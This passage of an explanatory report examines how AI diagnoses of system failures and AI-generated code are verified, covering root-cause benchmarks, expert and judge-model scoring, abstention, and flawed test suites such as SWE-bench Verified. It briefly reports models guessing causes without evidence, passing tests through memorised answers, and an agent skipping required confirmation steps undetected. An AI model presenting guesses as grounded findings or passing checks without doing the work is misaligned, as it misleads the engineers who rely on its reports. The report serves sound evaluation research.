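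A request that large suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the training texts. The agent tested this on a single machine with long texts, and the same error appeared in about three minutes. It also appeared when the agent divided up the work in other ways, so communication among the eight machines wasn't the cause. The agent then read the code and found a step in the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to others, that needed room for (b × L) × (b × n) × 512 numbers. Here b is the number of texts, L is the number of tokens (word fragments) in each, and n is the number of stored entries per text. After allowing for the way the software rounds memory requests, this formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

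This is much stronger evidence than a recovery. A wrong theory might predict that the job would run out of memory, but would be very unlikely to predict 16 exact amounts. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one machine. Some training faults take more compute to reproduce because they appear only with the full model or after thousands of steps.

In Plumbline's usual procedure, the agent confirms the diagnosis with a final run that repeats the failed job with one thing changed. Training jobs suit this test because no customer is waiting on them and the same data can be used again. The main obstacle is cost, since a full-scale rerun can occupy dozens of expensive processors. Such a test is rarely possible on a live service, because its users won't send the same requests in the same order again.

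A rerun can succeed by chance, so one success doesn't prove that the changed step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agents, replaces one step of a run and executes all the later steps again. It tries several replacements for each step and treats the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. Suppose that a failed run has a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun, whatever was changed. With five replacements, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, so the method could often identify a harmless step as the cause. Canale and Soulis's comparison with the original action guards against this.

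An experiment can also mislead because of how the engineer carries it out. Google gives the example of an engineer who tests the connection to a database from a personal workstation. The test fails, but only because a firewall blocks connections from everywhere except the application's server. Turning on detailed logging to investigate a slow service can also slow it further, and then the engineer can't tell whether the problem is getting worse by itself.

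### Checking a diagnosis against the written record

If nobody can run an experiment, the best remaining standard is often the *post-mortem*, the account that engineers write after an incident. It usually draws on much more evidence than anyone had during the outage. But the engineers faced all the difficulties above, so the cause they give is a judgement that may be wrong or incomplete.

Published post-mortems may also leave out some of the causes, because engineers write them under operational and disclosure constraints, according to Tran and colleagues, who built CloudIR-Bench from 950 of them. When Gmail delayed messages around the world in April 2022, Google said publicly that a configuration change had "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic", but didn't identify the setting. If a model named the right setting, nobody outside Google could confirm it from that report, whereas a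 vague answer about a configuration change would match.

Researchers also need a way to compare a model's free-text answer with the recorded cause. Tran and colleagues used four common automatic measures. BLEU-4 counts the short word sequences that two texts share. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings.

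None of these measures can show whether the diagnosed cause is correct. For five and a half hours in July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace couldn't attach files to support requests. The recorded cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, a system that distributes incoming requests among servers. A model's diagnosis was that the file-upload function had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". This diagnosis scored highly, although it was wrong and vague enough to fit almost any upload failure.

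Tran and colleagues trace this to how people write about causes, often in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the cause. A is already in the incident summary, so the model only has to repeat it. For example, "Users could not upload files due to a database failure" shares eight of its ten words with "Users could not upload files due to a load balancer change", and only the words that name the cause differ.

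Tran and colleagues checked three models' answers by hand for 25 incidents from each of the five systems. Of the 375 proposed root causes, 99 (26.4%) were correct, and only 7 of those matched the recorded cause precisely. The most common fault they identified in the wrong answers was invented detail.

The 26.4% doesn't measure what current models can do, because the three models tested were GPT-4.1 and two fairly small open models, all well behind today's best. They also had only a title and a short summary, with no telemetry. The summary of the upload failure didn't mention a load balancer, so even a perfect investigator could only have guessed the cause. The scoring problem applies to any model, though, and probably matters more as models write better, because their wrong answers will describe the symptoms more accurately.

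### Expert judgement at Volvo

Experts who know the system and have seen the eventual fix should do better than a word count. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless trucks in mines and quarries. An investigation there often starts with several gigabytes of recorded vehicle data and a brief ticket saying, for instance, that a truck stopped unexpectedly. The researchers wanted a method that could work from the recording alone, without reconstructing or repeating the incident.

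They built a workflow in which several copies of Claude Sonnet 5 investigate separately, using different techniques, and a final stage merges and ranks their hypotheses. If the person who filed the ticket had a theory, only one copy sees it, so it can't influence the others. The researchers tested the workflow on 12 solved incidents they had not used during development. For each incident, the models could see the code only as it was just before the fix.

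Scoring the fault's location was fairly easy, because the fix shows which files the engineers changed. In 10 of the 12 cases, at least one of the workflow's top three hypotheses pointed to a faulty file. A single agent with the same model and tools succeeded in 8 cases. It typically cost $0.94 per incident, compared with $8.69 for the workflow.

Two engineers from the team that develops the driving software then read the ticket and the fix, and rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 without knowing how the workflow had ranked it. A 4 meant that the hypothesis identified the right defect, even if it was partly wrong about how the defect had caused the failure. A 3 meant that it named only a contributing factor or the right subsystem. A case counted as solved if any of the three hypotheses received at least a 4.

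One expert accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4. The stricter expert accepted nothing that the more lenient one rejected, and gave ratings about half a point lower on average. They gave the same rating to only 31% of the hypotheses. If the threshold for acceptance had been 3, both would have accepted something in 8 cases, so much of the disagreement was about how complete an explanation has to be.

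In one of the disputed cases, a truck tilted its trailer with the dump body raised during a safety test. A check on the angle stopped the truck, as it should have. But after a remote restart, the truck finished dumping its load at the same dangerous tilt. According to the workflow, the restart had created a new safety check that reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out, and the truck had finished dumping by then. The lenient expert rated this explanation a 4, and the stricter expert rated it a 3.

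The workflow did not always both find the right code and explain the failure. In three cases, it pointed to a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither expert accepted any of its explanations. In another case, it missed all the changed code, but both experts accepted its first explanation. That fix had changed 17 files, so matching file names was a poor test of the diagnosis.

Seegers and colleagues also gave the hypotheses to two judge models, with the same instructions and the same view of the fix. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in 5 of the 12 cases and agreed with the stricter expert on 9 of the 12. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted an explanation in 9 cases, the same 9 as the lenient expert. It was judging hypotheses that Claude had written, which may have made it more lenient.

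Agreement among the investigating copies was also an unreliable guide to the right diagnosis. In one incident, a truck on a ramp stopped at the edge of a drop, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the drop. The truck had briefly gone over the speed limit, which switched off the software's search for impassable ground and so hid the edge. The person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control, and only one copy found the actual cause. The workflow favours hypotheses that several copies reach, so it ranked the right one third. All four raters gave that hypothesis a 4 or 5, but the lenient expert also accepted the one ranked first, which pointed to none of the code that the engineers had changed.

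The study covers only 12 incidents from one company, so the numbers could easily have been different. But the conditions favoured the two experts, who knew the software, could see the fix, and may even have worked on some of the defects. An engineer checking a model's diagnosis during an incident doesn't have the fix and has much less time. Since the experts still disagreed about 5 of the 12 cases, a lack of expertise can't be the only reason diagnoses are hard to verify.

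The workflow was still useful when its explanations failed, because it also produced a timeline of the important events in each recording. In eight cases, both experts said the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. In two of those cases, neither expert had accepted any explanation. An engineer can check a timeline against the recording entry by entry, without first deciding what caused what.

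Seegers and colleagues suggest that future systems could test each hypothesis by running it as a simulated scenario. If a simulated truck finished dumping at a dangerous tilt after a restart, but not when the new safety check started with the true angle, the experts would have much less reason to disagree about what the faulty check did. They might still disagree about whether to call it the root cause.

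## How often do models find the right cause with the right evidence?

Researchers counting correct diagnoses can avoid many of these disputes by causing the failures themselves, a method called fault injection. They then know the cause and don't need to ask experts, who might disagree as the Volvo engineers did. Many recent tests of diagnostic models use this method.

### Breaking a system on purpose

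Fault injection is hard because modern systems repair themselves. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, Cloud-OpsBench, on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines and moves or restarts them when something goes wrong. If a tester bars new programs from one machine to leave a program with nowhere to run, Kubernetes may start it on another machine, leaving no failure to diagnose.

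Wang and colleagues therefore used software agents to inject and check each fault automatically. The agents restored the system to a clean state, confirmed that it was healthy, and injected the fault. They then checked that the fault was active, that the component had failed as expected, and that any symptoms expected elsewhere had appeared. If any of these was missing, they could correct the plan up to three times. Of 800 planned faults, 46 never produced stable, diagnosable symptoms, which left the 754 cases in the benchmark.

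For each case, the researchers saved the system's responses to the diagnostic queries an agent might make, so every model investigates the same incident. On a live system, the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next. They saved about 600 responses per case for OnlineBoutique, a demonstration shop made of 11 services, and 1,700 for TrainTicket, a demonstration booking system with 41.

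This method leaves out much of what makes real incidents difficult. Each case has a single fault, and Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the saved responses contained every fact the diagnosis required. Google's slow application would not have qualified, because its telemetry didn't cover the code at fault. The agents also choose from lists of possible components and fault types, which engineers don't have during an outage.

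Some of the failures used to test models are also too easy to diagnose. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing datasets, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptom, so simple correlation was enough to find it. A high score on those cases is weak evidence that a model could diagnose an incident like Cloudflare's, where the visible errors were far from the database that triggered them.

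### What complete evidence looks like

In one of the TrainTicket cases, the agent starts with only a report that payments are failing. The cause is a database in read-only mode, which lets programs read data but not save it. To trace the failure, the agent has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the list, and request that service's logs, which contain messages about rejected writes.

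The agent then has to distinguish the service that logged the errors from the database that caused them. Several TrainTicket services share one database, and Wang and colleagues saw agents blame a service for database errors that had merely appeared in its logs. They generally count the evidence as complete only if the agent observed the faulty state itself, in this case the database's read-only mode.

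An agent could also guess "read-only database" from the complaint alone and have its answer marked correct. An engineer given only that guess would have to do the whole investigation to check it. With the list of dependencies and the relevant log lines, the engineer could retrace the steps in a few minutes. This evidence is the closest thing a diagnosis has to a certificate, although it can't rule out every other explanation.

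Wang and colleagues write the required evidence as a logical formula. In another of their cases, the shop's shipping service has stopped responding. Kubernetes finds the programs behind a service by matching labels, and this service is looking for the label "shipping_service" while the program carries the label "shippingservice". The formula for this type of fault is

M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M1 is the fact that the service has no programs behind it, M2 is the label it is looking for, and M3 is the label the program actually carries. M4 is a configuration file that shows both labels, so an agent that reads this file can skip M2 and M3.

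One agent established M1 and M2 and correctly reported a mismatch, but it never looked up the program's label, so it had not seen the mismatch and had probably guessed it from the underscore. Wang and colleagues score partial evidence by averaging the parts joined by "and" and taking the best of the parts joined by "or". This agent scores [1 + max(0, (1 + 0)/2)]/2 = 0.75.

Eleven models correctly identified both the component and the fault type in an average of 59% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1 scored highest on OnlineBoutique, at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket, at 68%. GPT-5 was also right in 68% of OnlineBoutique cases, but nearly half of its correct diagnoses on each system lacked some of the required evidence. These diagnoses made up 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases.

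Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models to check whether the formulas were too strict. In 5 of them, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the formula didn't include. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it back to the faulty setting. In the other 22, the agent had guessed when the evidence still fitted more than one fault.

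Some of the 73 investigations that stopped early still had good evidence for their diagnoses. For example, a log message about rejected writes is good evidence that a database is read-only. Wang and colleagues accept that such messages often point to the right fault, but they want the agent to inspect the faulty setting before anyone changes it. The 33.1% figure therefore overstates how much GPT-5 guessed, and better measures how often a verifier would have to finish the investigation.

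The lists of allowed answers probably help agents guess. In one case, a service's code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, and the slowest tenth of its responses went from taking at least 2 milliseconds to at least 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening it. An engineer would be unlikely to propose a deliberate delay without reading the code, but "artificial delay" was one of the allowed answers.

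Complete evidence didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Qwen3-14B, a small model, collected all the evidence the formula required and still named the wrong cause in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5. A verifier who checked only that the investigation was thorough would have accepted these wrong answers.

### Naming the cause and explaining the path

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether agents could connect the cause to the symptom. The researchers labelled the propagation path in 500 failures by starting from the known injected fault and verifying each effect in turn. This is easier than working backwards from a symptom, which may have many possible causes.

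*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) tested 11 models, which on average found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So about one in five diagnoses that named a correct service lacked such a path. The paper calls these successes "keyword luck", and a benchmark that records only the final component can't distinguish them from grounded diagnoses. Code has a similar problem. Up to 23.2% of the coding runs that pass their tests do so by a chaotic or unverified process, according to *DataTrace* (2026).

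Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied the paths in more detail. They ran nine agent systems on 500 injected TrainTicket failures with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and reran one of the systems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 investigations. At the end of each, the agent named a root cause and drew the path it thought the fault had taken. The researchers compared this drawing with a path they had checked by hand, using two scores:

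Node F1 = 2|V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

V is the set of services in the agent's drawing and E is the set of links between them. V* and E* are the true sets, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a fault spreads from a database to the order service and then to the payment service, but an agent draws a single link from the database to the payment service. It has included two of the three nodes, so its node F1 is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8. It has missed both true links, so its edge F1 is 0. Leaving out one service can make an agent miss two links, which partly explains why every system in the study had lower edge scores than node scores.

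The system that Lu and colleagues ran with both models gave these results:

| | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Named a correct root-cause service | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| The same, when the fault was five links from the symptom | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| Node F1 when the named service was correct | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Edge F1 when the named service was correct | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Sonnet found the faulty service more often than Qwen, especially when the service was at the end of a long path. But in their correct answers, Sonnet drew the path no more accurately than Qwen. This comparison may be slightly unfair to Sonnet because its correct answers include more long paths, which are probably harder to draw. Still, an engineer given a correct answer by either model would have had about the same number of links to fix.

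These scores measure the agent's explanation, not what it looked at, and an agent could draw a link it had never investigated. Wang and colleagues instead record which facts the agent retrieved and ignore its explanation. An engineer checking a diagnosis needs both the explanation and a record of what the agent retrieved.

### How investigations go wrong

Lu and colleagues also read the 154 failed investigations by the system they had run with both models. They sorted the errors into three groups: the agent never looked for the decisive evidence, found it but misread it, or reasoned in a way the evidence didn't support. One investigation could contain several errors.

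Qwen's failures mostly came from not checking the evidence. In 68% of them, it claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without examining the calls between them. In 52%, it never compared the incident with a healthy period, so it could mistake a long-standing oddity for a new problem. Sonnet checked more of the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its failures, it confused the service making a call with the service receiving it. For example, when one service waits too long for another to respond, the delay appears in the caller's records even if the other service is at fault.

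With both models, failed runs took more rounds of queries than successful ones because the agents investigated unrelated services or repeated shallow searches.

Lu and colleagues turned the list of errors into added checks called DiagGuard. Before the first query, DiagGuard gives the agent an overview of the available data and a reminder of the checks that agents tend to skip. When the agent drafts an answer, DiagGuard prompts it to reconcile the answer with the evidence it has collected. None of the checks contain information about the true cause.

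In one incident, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed requests. Without the checks, the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy and never looked at the storage machines. With the checks, the agent extended its search and found the faulty machine.

The checks raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of benchmark, model and agent system tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 incidents, where 3.5 points is two incidents, and the largest gain was for a system that started at 3.5% accuracy. The most reliable figure comes from a test on 400 other incidents, repeated five times, where average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. The agent ran on the same model but used nearly twice as much text per incident. Agents confused the two sides of a call no less often, so the checks seem to have helped them find evidence more than interpret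 it.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* tried to isolate reasoning errors. It gave six open models a list of alerts already extracted from the telemetry and a map of how the components depended on one another. The models didn't have to write code or search through gigabytes of data, so their mistakes could be attributed more confidently to reasoning. The paper compiled a list of 16 common reasoning failures from 48,000 simulated failures, using a judge model to label the transcripts. Some of these reasoning failures predicted whether the final answer was correct.

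That might help a verifier, who could look for bad reasoning without knowing the true cause. Across the 57 incidents, Lu and colleagues found an average of 3.29 types of error per wrong investigation and 0.71 per correct one. But they had the true paths for reference. An engineer reading a transcript during an outage wouldn't have them, and might not notice that the agent had missed the decisive evidence.

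### Is a more intelligent model what is missing?

Stronger models name more causes correctly. When Xu and colleagues released the OpenRCA benchmark in January 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11.34% of it. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 34.9%, although part of the gain may come from the software around the model. Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software, tests whether models can identify the code change that caused an incident. Its *RCA Bench* includes changes that look responsible but aren't, and incidents that no code change caused. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 108 trials, and Gemini 4 Argon has matched that result.

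Scores on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 59 Kubernetes incidents developed with IBM, are much lower. A model gets zero for an incident if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the one true cause and one wrong component earns 0.5. At launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. The current leaders on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page are GPT-5.6 Sol with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

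Some of the lost points may not reflect bad diagnosis. According to Artificial Analysis, models that investigate for a long time tend to name the mechanism that injected the fault, which counts as a false answer even though that mechanism literally caused the failure. Even when researchers break a system themselves, they have to decide which cause in the chain counts as the right answer.

The newest models still find it harder to explain a failure than to name its source. Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* tests whether models can reconstruct how a failure spread between services, and in October 2026 the best pass rate was 65%. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record at finding the code change that caused a failure, but its score on this benchmark was only 0.726, the highest of any model. The small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.626, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.612. The benchmark has just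 17 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but greater general ability clearly didn't bring a large advantage.

A model may also fail because it doesn't know the particular system. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested this on part of OpenRCA with a single model, GPT-5.2. They extracted the unusual measurements from each half-hour in advance, gave the model the same evidence every time, and varied what they told it about interpreting that evidence.

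Their most effective method was to mine rules from earlier cases. They gave an agent the correct answer to each earlier case and had it reconstruct a chain of evidence leading to that answer. A second agent compared this chain with the model's original reasoning and wrote rules that would have helped, such as how to tell apart faults with similar symptoms. Each rule had to cite a specific measurement, log entry or trace.

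The researchers then tried the rules on a second installation of the same software, with the same types of fault but different individual components. The share of cases with every requested detail correct rose from 14.10% (11 of 78) to 35.90% (28 of 78). The share was 24.36% with rules the researchers had developed by hand with help from an AI assistant, and 19.23% with rules written by a model that knew only the names of the faults and measurements. Most of the gain therefore came from the details of past cases.

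Somebody had to establish the right answers to the earlier cases to produce this knowledge, and the rules may not transfer to different software. Gopal and Krishnan also warn that a model that already has the answer can build a chain of evidence that the data alone wouldn't have singled out. This matters to verifiers because a model that has settled on a wrong cause may be able to support it just as fluently.

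Advice on how to investigate helped less. The model had been following a five-step procedure that included favouring the earliest anomaly. When Gopal and Krishnan removed the procedure and gave the model no rules, it solved 22 cases instead of 11. Given the number of comparisons they made, that difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the procedure helped.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models through all of OpenRCA and sorted the failures into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the most common types persisted in both weaker and stronger models, and better prompts alone didn't remove them.

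The software around a model can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues tested GLM-5.1 with Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and with a basic loop in which the model makes a query, reads the result and decides what to do next. On TrainTicket, the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% with the basic loop to 81% with Codex. Accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%. With Codex, the model made more queries and kept going until it had more of the evidence.

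### Finding the cause and choosing it

An agent can fail to consider the true cause, or consider it and choose another. Better judgment among candidates can fix only the second problem. For example, if an agent considers the true cause in 60% of incidents and chooses it in 70% of those, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Even perfect judgment would raise that only to 60%.

Gopal and Krishnan describe GALA, a diagnostic system in which statistical methods list suspected causes and language models mainly reorder them. If the real cause is missing from the list, a more intelligent language model can't do much to help.

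Knowing which source of measurements to use can matter more than the method of analysis. Gopal and Krishnan tested a very simple rule that ranks components by the size of their anomalies. When they specified the source, the true component was among the top three in 64.3% of cases. When they didn't, the figure was 14.3%, close to chance. Four more sophisticated statistical methods did worse than the simple rule even with the source specified.

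The repeated test by Lu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy could improve by choosing better among a model's answers. Without the added checks, a single run was right 43.5% of the time on average, but at least one of five runs was right in 62.3% of incidents. A verifier who always recognised the correct answer would therefore have raised accuracy by almost 19 percentage points without a better generator. With the checks, the figures were 52.5% and 73.0%. In the other 27% of incidents, all five runs were wrong, so a verifier could at best have rejected every answer.

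### Declining to name a cause

An agent can also answer that it doesn't know, but most of these benchmarks don't reward it for doing so. Wang and colleagues score a missing answer the same as a wrong one. Under that rule, a model should always guess, since a guess might be right.

During an outage, a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves engineers an hour and a wrong one wastes four. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, offering it saves p − 4(1 − p) hours on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. Otherwise, the system should withhold the diagnosis or at least label it as a guess.

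*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a system that looks for the network fault behind a customer's problem and can decline to answer. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has used it for three years. CoreSec follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. Its main difficulty is that a large network always has faults. At any time, between 0.3% and 1% of the links show one, and most of these faults are unrelated to the incident under investigation.

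Azure's earlier systems gave each telemetry source a weight, added up the scores, and named the component with the highest total as the cause. Because some component always had the highest total, the systems named a cause even when the network wasn't at fault. Their false positive rate ranged from 18% to 22%, and adjusting the weights to reduce one kind of error increased another.

CoreSec instead gives each source a fixed role. For example, it gives no verdict on the cable between a server and a network switch unless it has a recent signal from the server's network card showing whether the connection is live. A certain kind of timeout is enough by itself to blame the cable. Error counts must be consistent with a fault but aren't enough on their own, and recent software events on the switch count only as supporting evidence.

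Each source also has two thresholds. A component looks healthy below the lower one and faulty above the upper one, and the source counts as undecided in between. CoreSec repeats the analysis every five minutes for 16 minutes, so it can still reach a verdict if better evidence arrives.

The system has processed more than 700,000 incidents, with a false positive rate below 1%. Gaikwad and Pandey count every refusal to answer as a missed diagnosis. Refusals fell from 10% of incidents at first to 1.5% in the most recent six months, so the low false positive rate doesn't come from refusing to diagnose most incidents.

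CoreSec also records which sources supported each decision and which were undecided, so an engineer can check its reasoning against the telemetry. Its designers could write the rules because CoreSec considers only five kinds of network component in a known layout, and they had years of past incidents to learn from. Such rules would be much harder to write for every program in an online shop, where a fault may be in code written that morning.

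## What does passing its tests show about generated code?

Engineers can check code by running it as often as they like before anyone depends on it, which they can't do with a diagnosis. They usually use automatic tests, each of which compares the program's result for one input with a stored answer. For example, a test might check that isLeapYear returns "false" for 1900.

### Unit tests, hidden tests and coverage

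A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program, such as a single function. A *regression test* is an old test that developers run again after changing the program, to find out whether the change broke something that used to work.

Researchers who score coding models usually hide the tests, because a model that could read the test for 1900 could write a function that returns "false" for 1900 and is still wrong about 1800. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark with hidden tests, consists of 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the report and the code from before the human fix, and writes its own fix. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others are regression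 tests, which should pass both before and after the fix. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a bad sign because lines that never ran are untested, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the code is correct. Suppose isLeapYear has a single line that checks whether the year is divisible by 4. One test with the year 2024 runs that line and passes, so coverage is 100%, but the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) therefore measures the strength of a set of tests by both its line coverage and how many programs with known bugs pass it.

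### How many tests are enough?

A proof of correctness can cover every input, but tests only sample them. Suppose a defect shows up on a share p of all inputs. One input chosen at random misses it with probability 1 − p, so n inputs chosen independently all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a defect affects one input in a thousand, the probability that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Getting that probability below 1% takes about 4,600 tests. A service that handles a million requests a day would hit the same defect about a thousand times a day.

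The version of isLeapYear that checks only for divisibility by 4 is wrong for 75 of the years from 1 to 9999. A test suite of 100 randomly chosen years would miss all 75 about 47% of the time. A tester who knows the calendar rule would try 1900 first and find the bug.

Real testers choose their inputs this way, so a few good tests can do better than thousands of random ones. But the choice depends on what the tester thinks could go wrong. A programmer who has forgotten the rule about centuries will leave it out of the function and won't think to test 1900. The same can happen when one model writes both the program and its tests.

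In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three open models each write 50 tests per problem for programming-competition problems to which people had submitted many wrong programs. A large share of the tests were invalid. The rest often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every known wrong program for fewer than one problem in ten. The models' own solutions did much better on these tests than on the official ones. Newer models probably write better tests, but even a capable test writer can misunderstand a problem in the same way as the program's writer.

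Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because tests that resemble each other tend to miss the same bugs. Ma and colleagues approximate the effect by replacing n in the formula with a smaller number of "effective" tests:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the tests, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of catching a certain bug, and ρ is 0.05. A hundred independent tests would almost certainly catch it, but a hundred correlated ones are equivalent to only about 17 independent ones and catch it about 83% of the time. Adding more tests can never make them equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 20, independent ones, so the chance of catching the bug can't rise above about 88%. When Ma and colleagues kept adding random tests in their experiments, detection did level off below 100%.

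*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a program that has to add up the distances from every item in a tree to the root. A tree is a structure like the folders on a computer, where every folder except the top one, the root, sits inside one other. A naive program walks from each item up to the root, one link at a time. This is fast on random trees because they are shallow. With 100,000 items that are a dozen links from the root on average, the program takes about 1.2 million steps. But if each folder contains only one other folder, the average distance is about 50,000 links and the program takes 5 billion steps. A random generator will practically never produce such a chain, so testing on a thousand random trees is little better than testing on ten.

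Some requirements are hard to test no matter how many inputs you try. If two withdrawals of $80 reach an account holding $100 at the same instant, each may read the balance before the other changes it, and the bank pays out $160. A test that makes one withdrawal at a time will never trigger this error. Security flaws may affect so few inputs that no random test would find them, but attackers search for those inputs deliberately.

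Other requirements are missing from the tests because the task description leaves them out. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, gives the example of an agent that has to issue a refund. Company policy requires the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards, but the task description mentions neither step. An agent that skipped both would pass a test that checks only whether the money arrived.

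### Wrong programs that pass

He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a large collection of programming problems, are wrong. In another collection, CodeContests, 46% of the programs that pass give the right answers but are too slow to pass human-written tests.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, estimates that extra tests and filtering cut the collection's rate of false positives (incorrect programs that pass the tests) from 62% to 4%. The extra tests were altered copies of existing inputs. Altering a small input is a good way to find an arithmetic mistake, but rarely produces the large, awkward input that exposes a slow program. This may be why so many slow programs remained.

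Ma and colleagues found similar problems in LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark. They submitted model-written solutions that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests to LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, which has its own private tests. Of these solutions, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard problems failed LeetCode's tests.

All these figures are shares of the passing programs, so they depend on the generator as well as the tests. Suppose a set of tests accepts every right program and 10% of wrong ones. If a weak model writes 100 programs and 10 are right, the tests accept those 10 and 9 wrong ones, so 47% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model writes 100 programs and 90 are right, the same tests accept those 90 and 1 wrong one, so only about 1% of the passing programs are wrong.

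This helps explain why test results are less trustworthy on hard problems. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same project, reports results for a small model with 7 billion parameters. Of the model's programs that passed TACO, an older set of tests, 53.8% were right on fairly hard problems, but only 17.8% on the hardest. The model probably solved few of the hardest problems, so most of its programs that passed TACO were wrong. With the project's own tests, the figures were 70.8% and 55.9%.

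To write these better tests, He and colleagues asked a model to describe several flawed ways of solving each problem, then write small programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. They got the expected answers by running up to eight human-written solutions on each input, and kept a test only if the solutions agreed.

### Right programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

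In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs so that the diagrams show variables' types. The tests load a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails every test in the file.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case, a human developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function with one change, and the benchmark's tests covered all three, but the description given to the models covered only one.

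OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, even if every other problem is sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some models passed these unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that wasn't in the problem description. The model's reasoning shows that the name came from the software's release notes. The model had been trained on the later version of the project, so its pass is weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

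OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review in which AI agents did most of the investigation. By then, the best models' score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

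Most of these faults arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found tests that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake, and task descriptions that referred to private Slack conversations.

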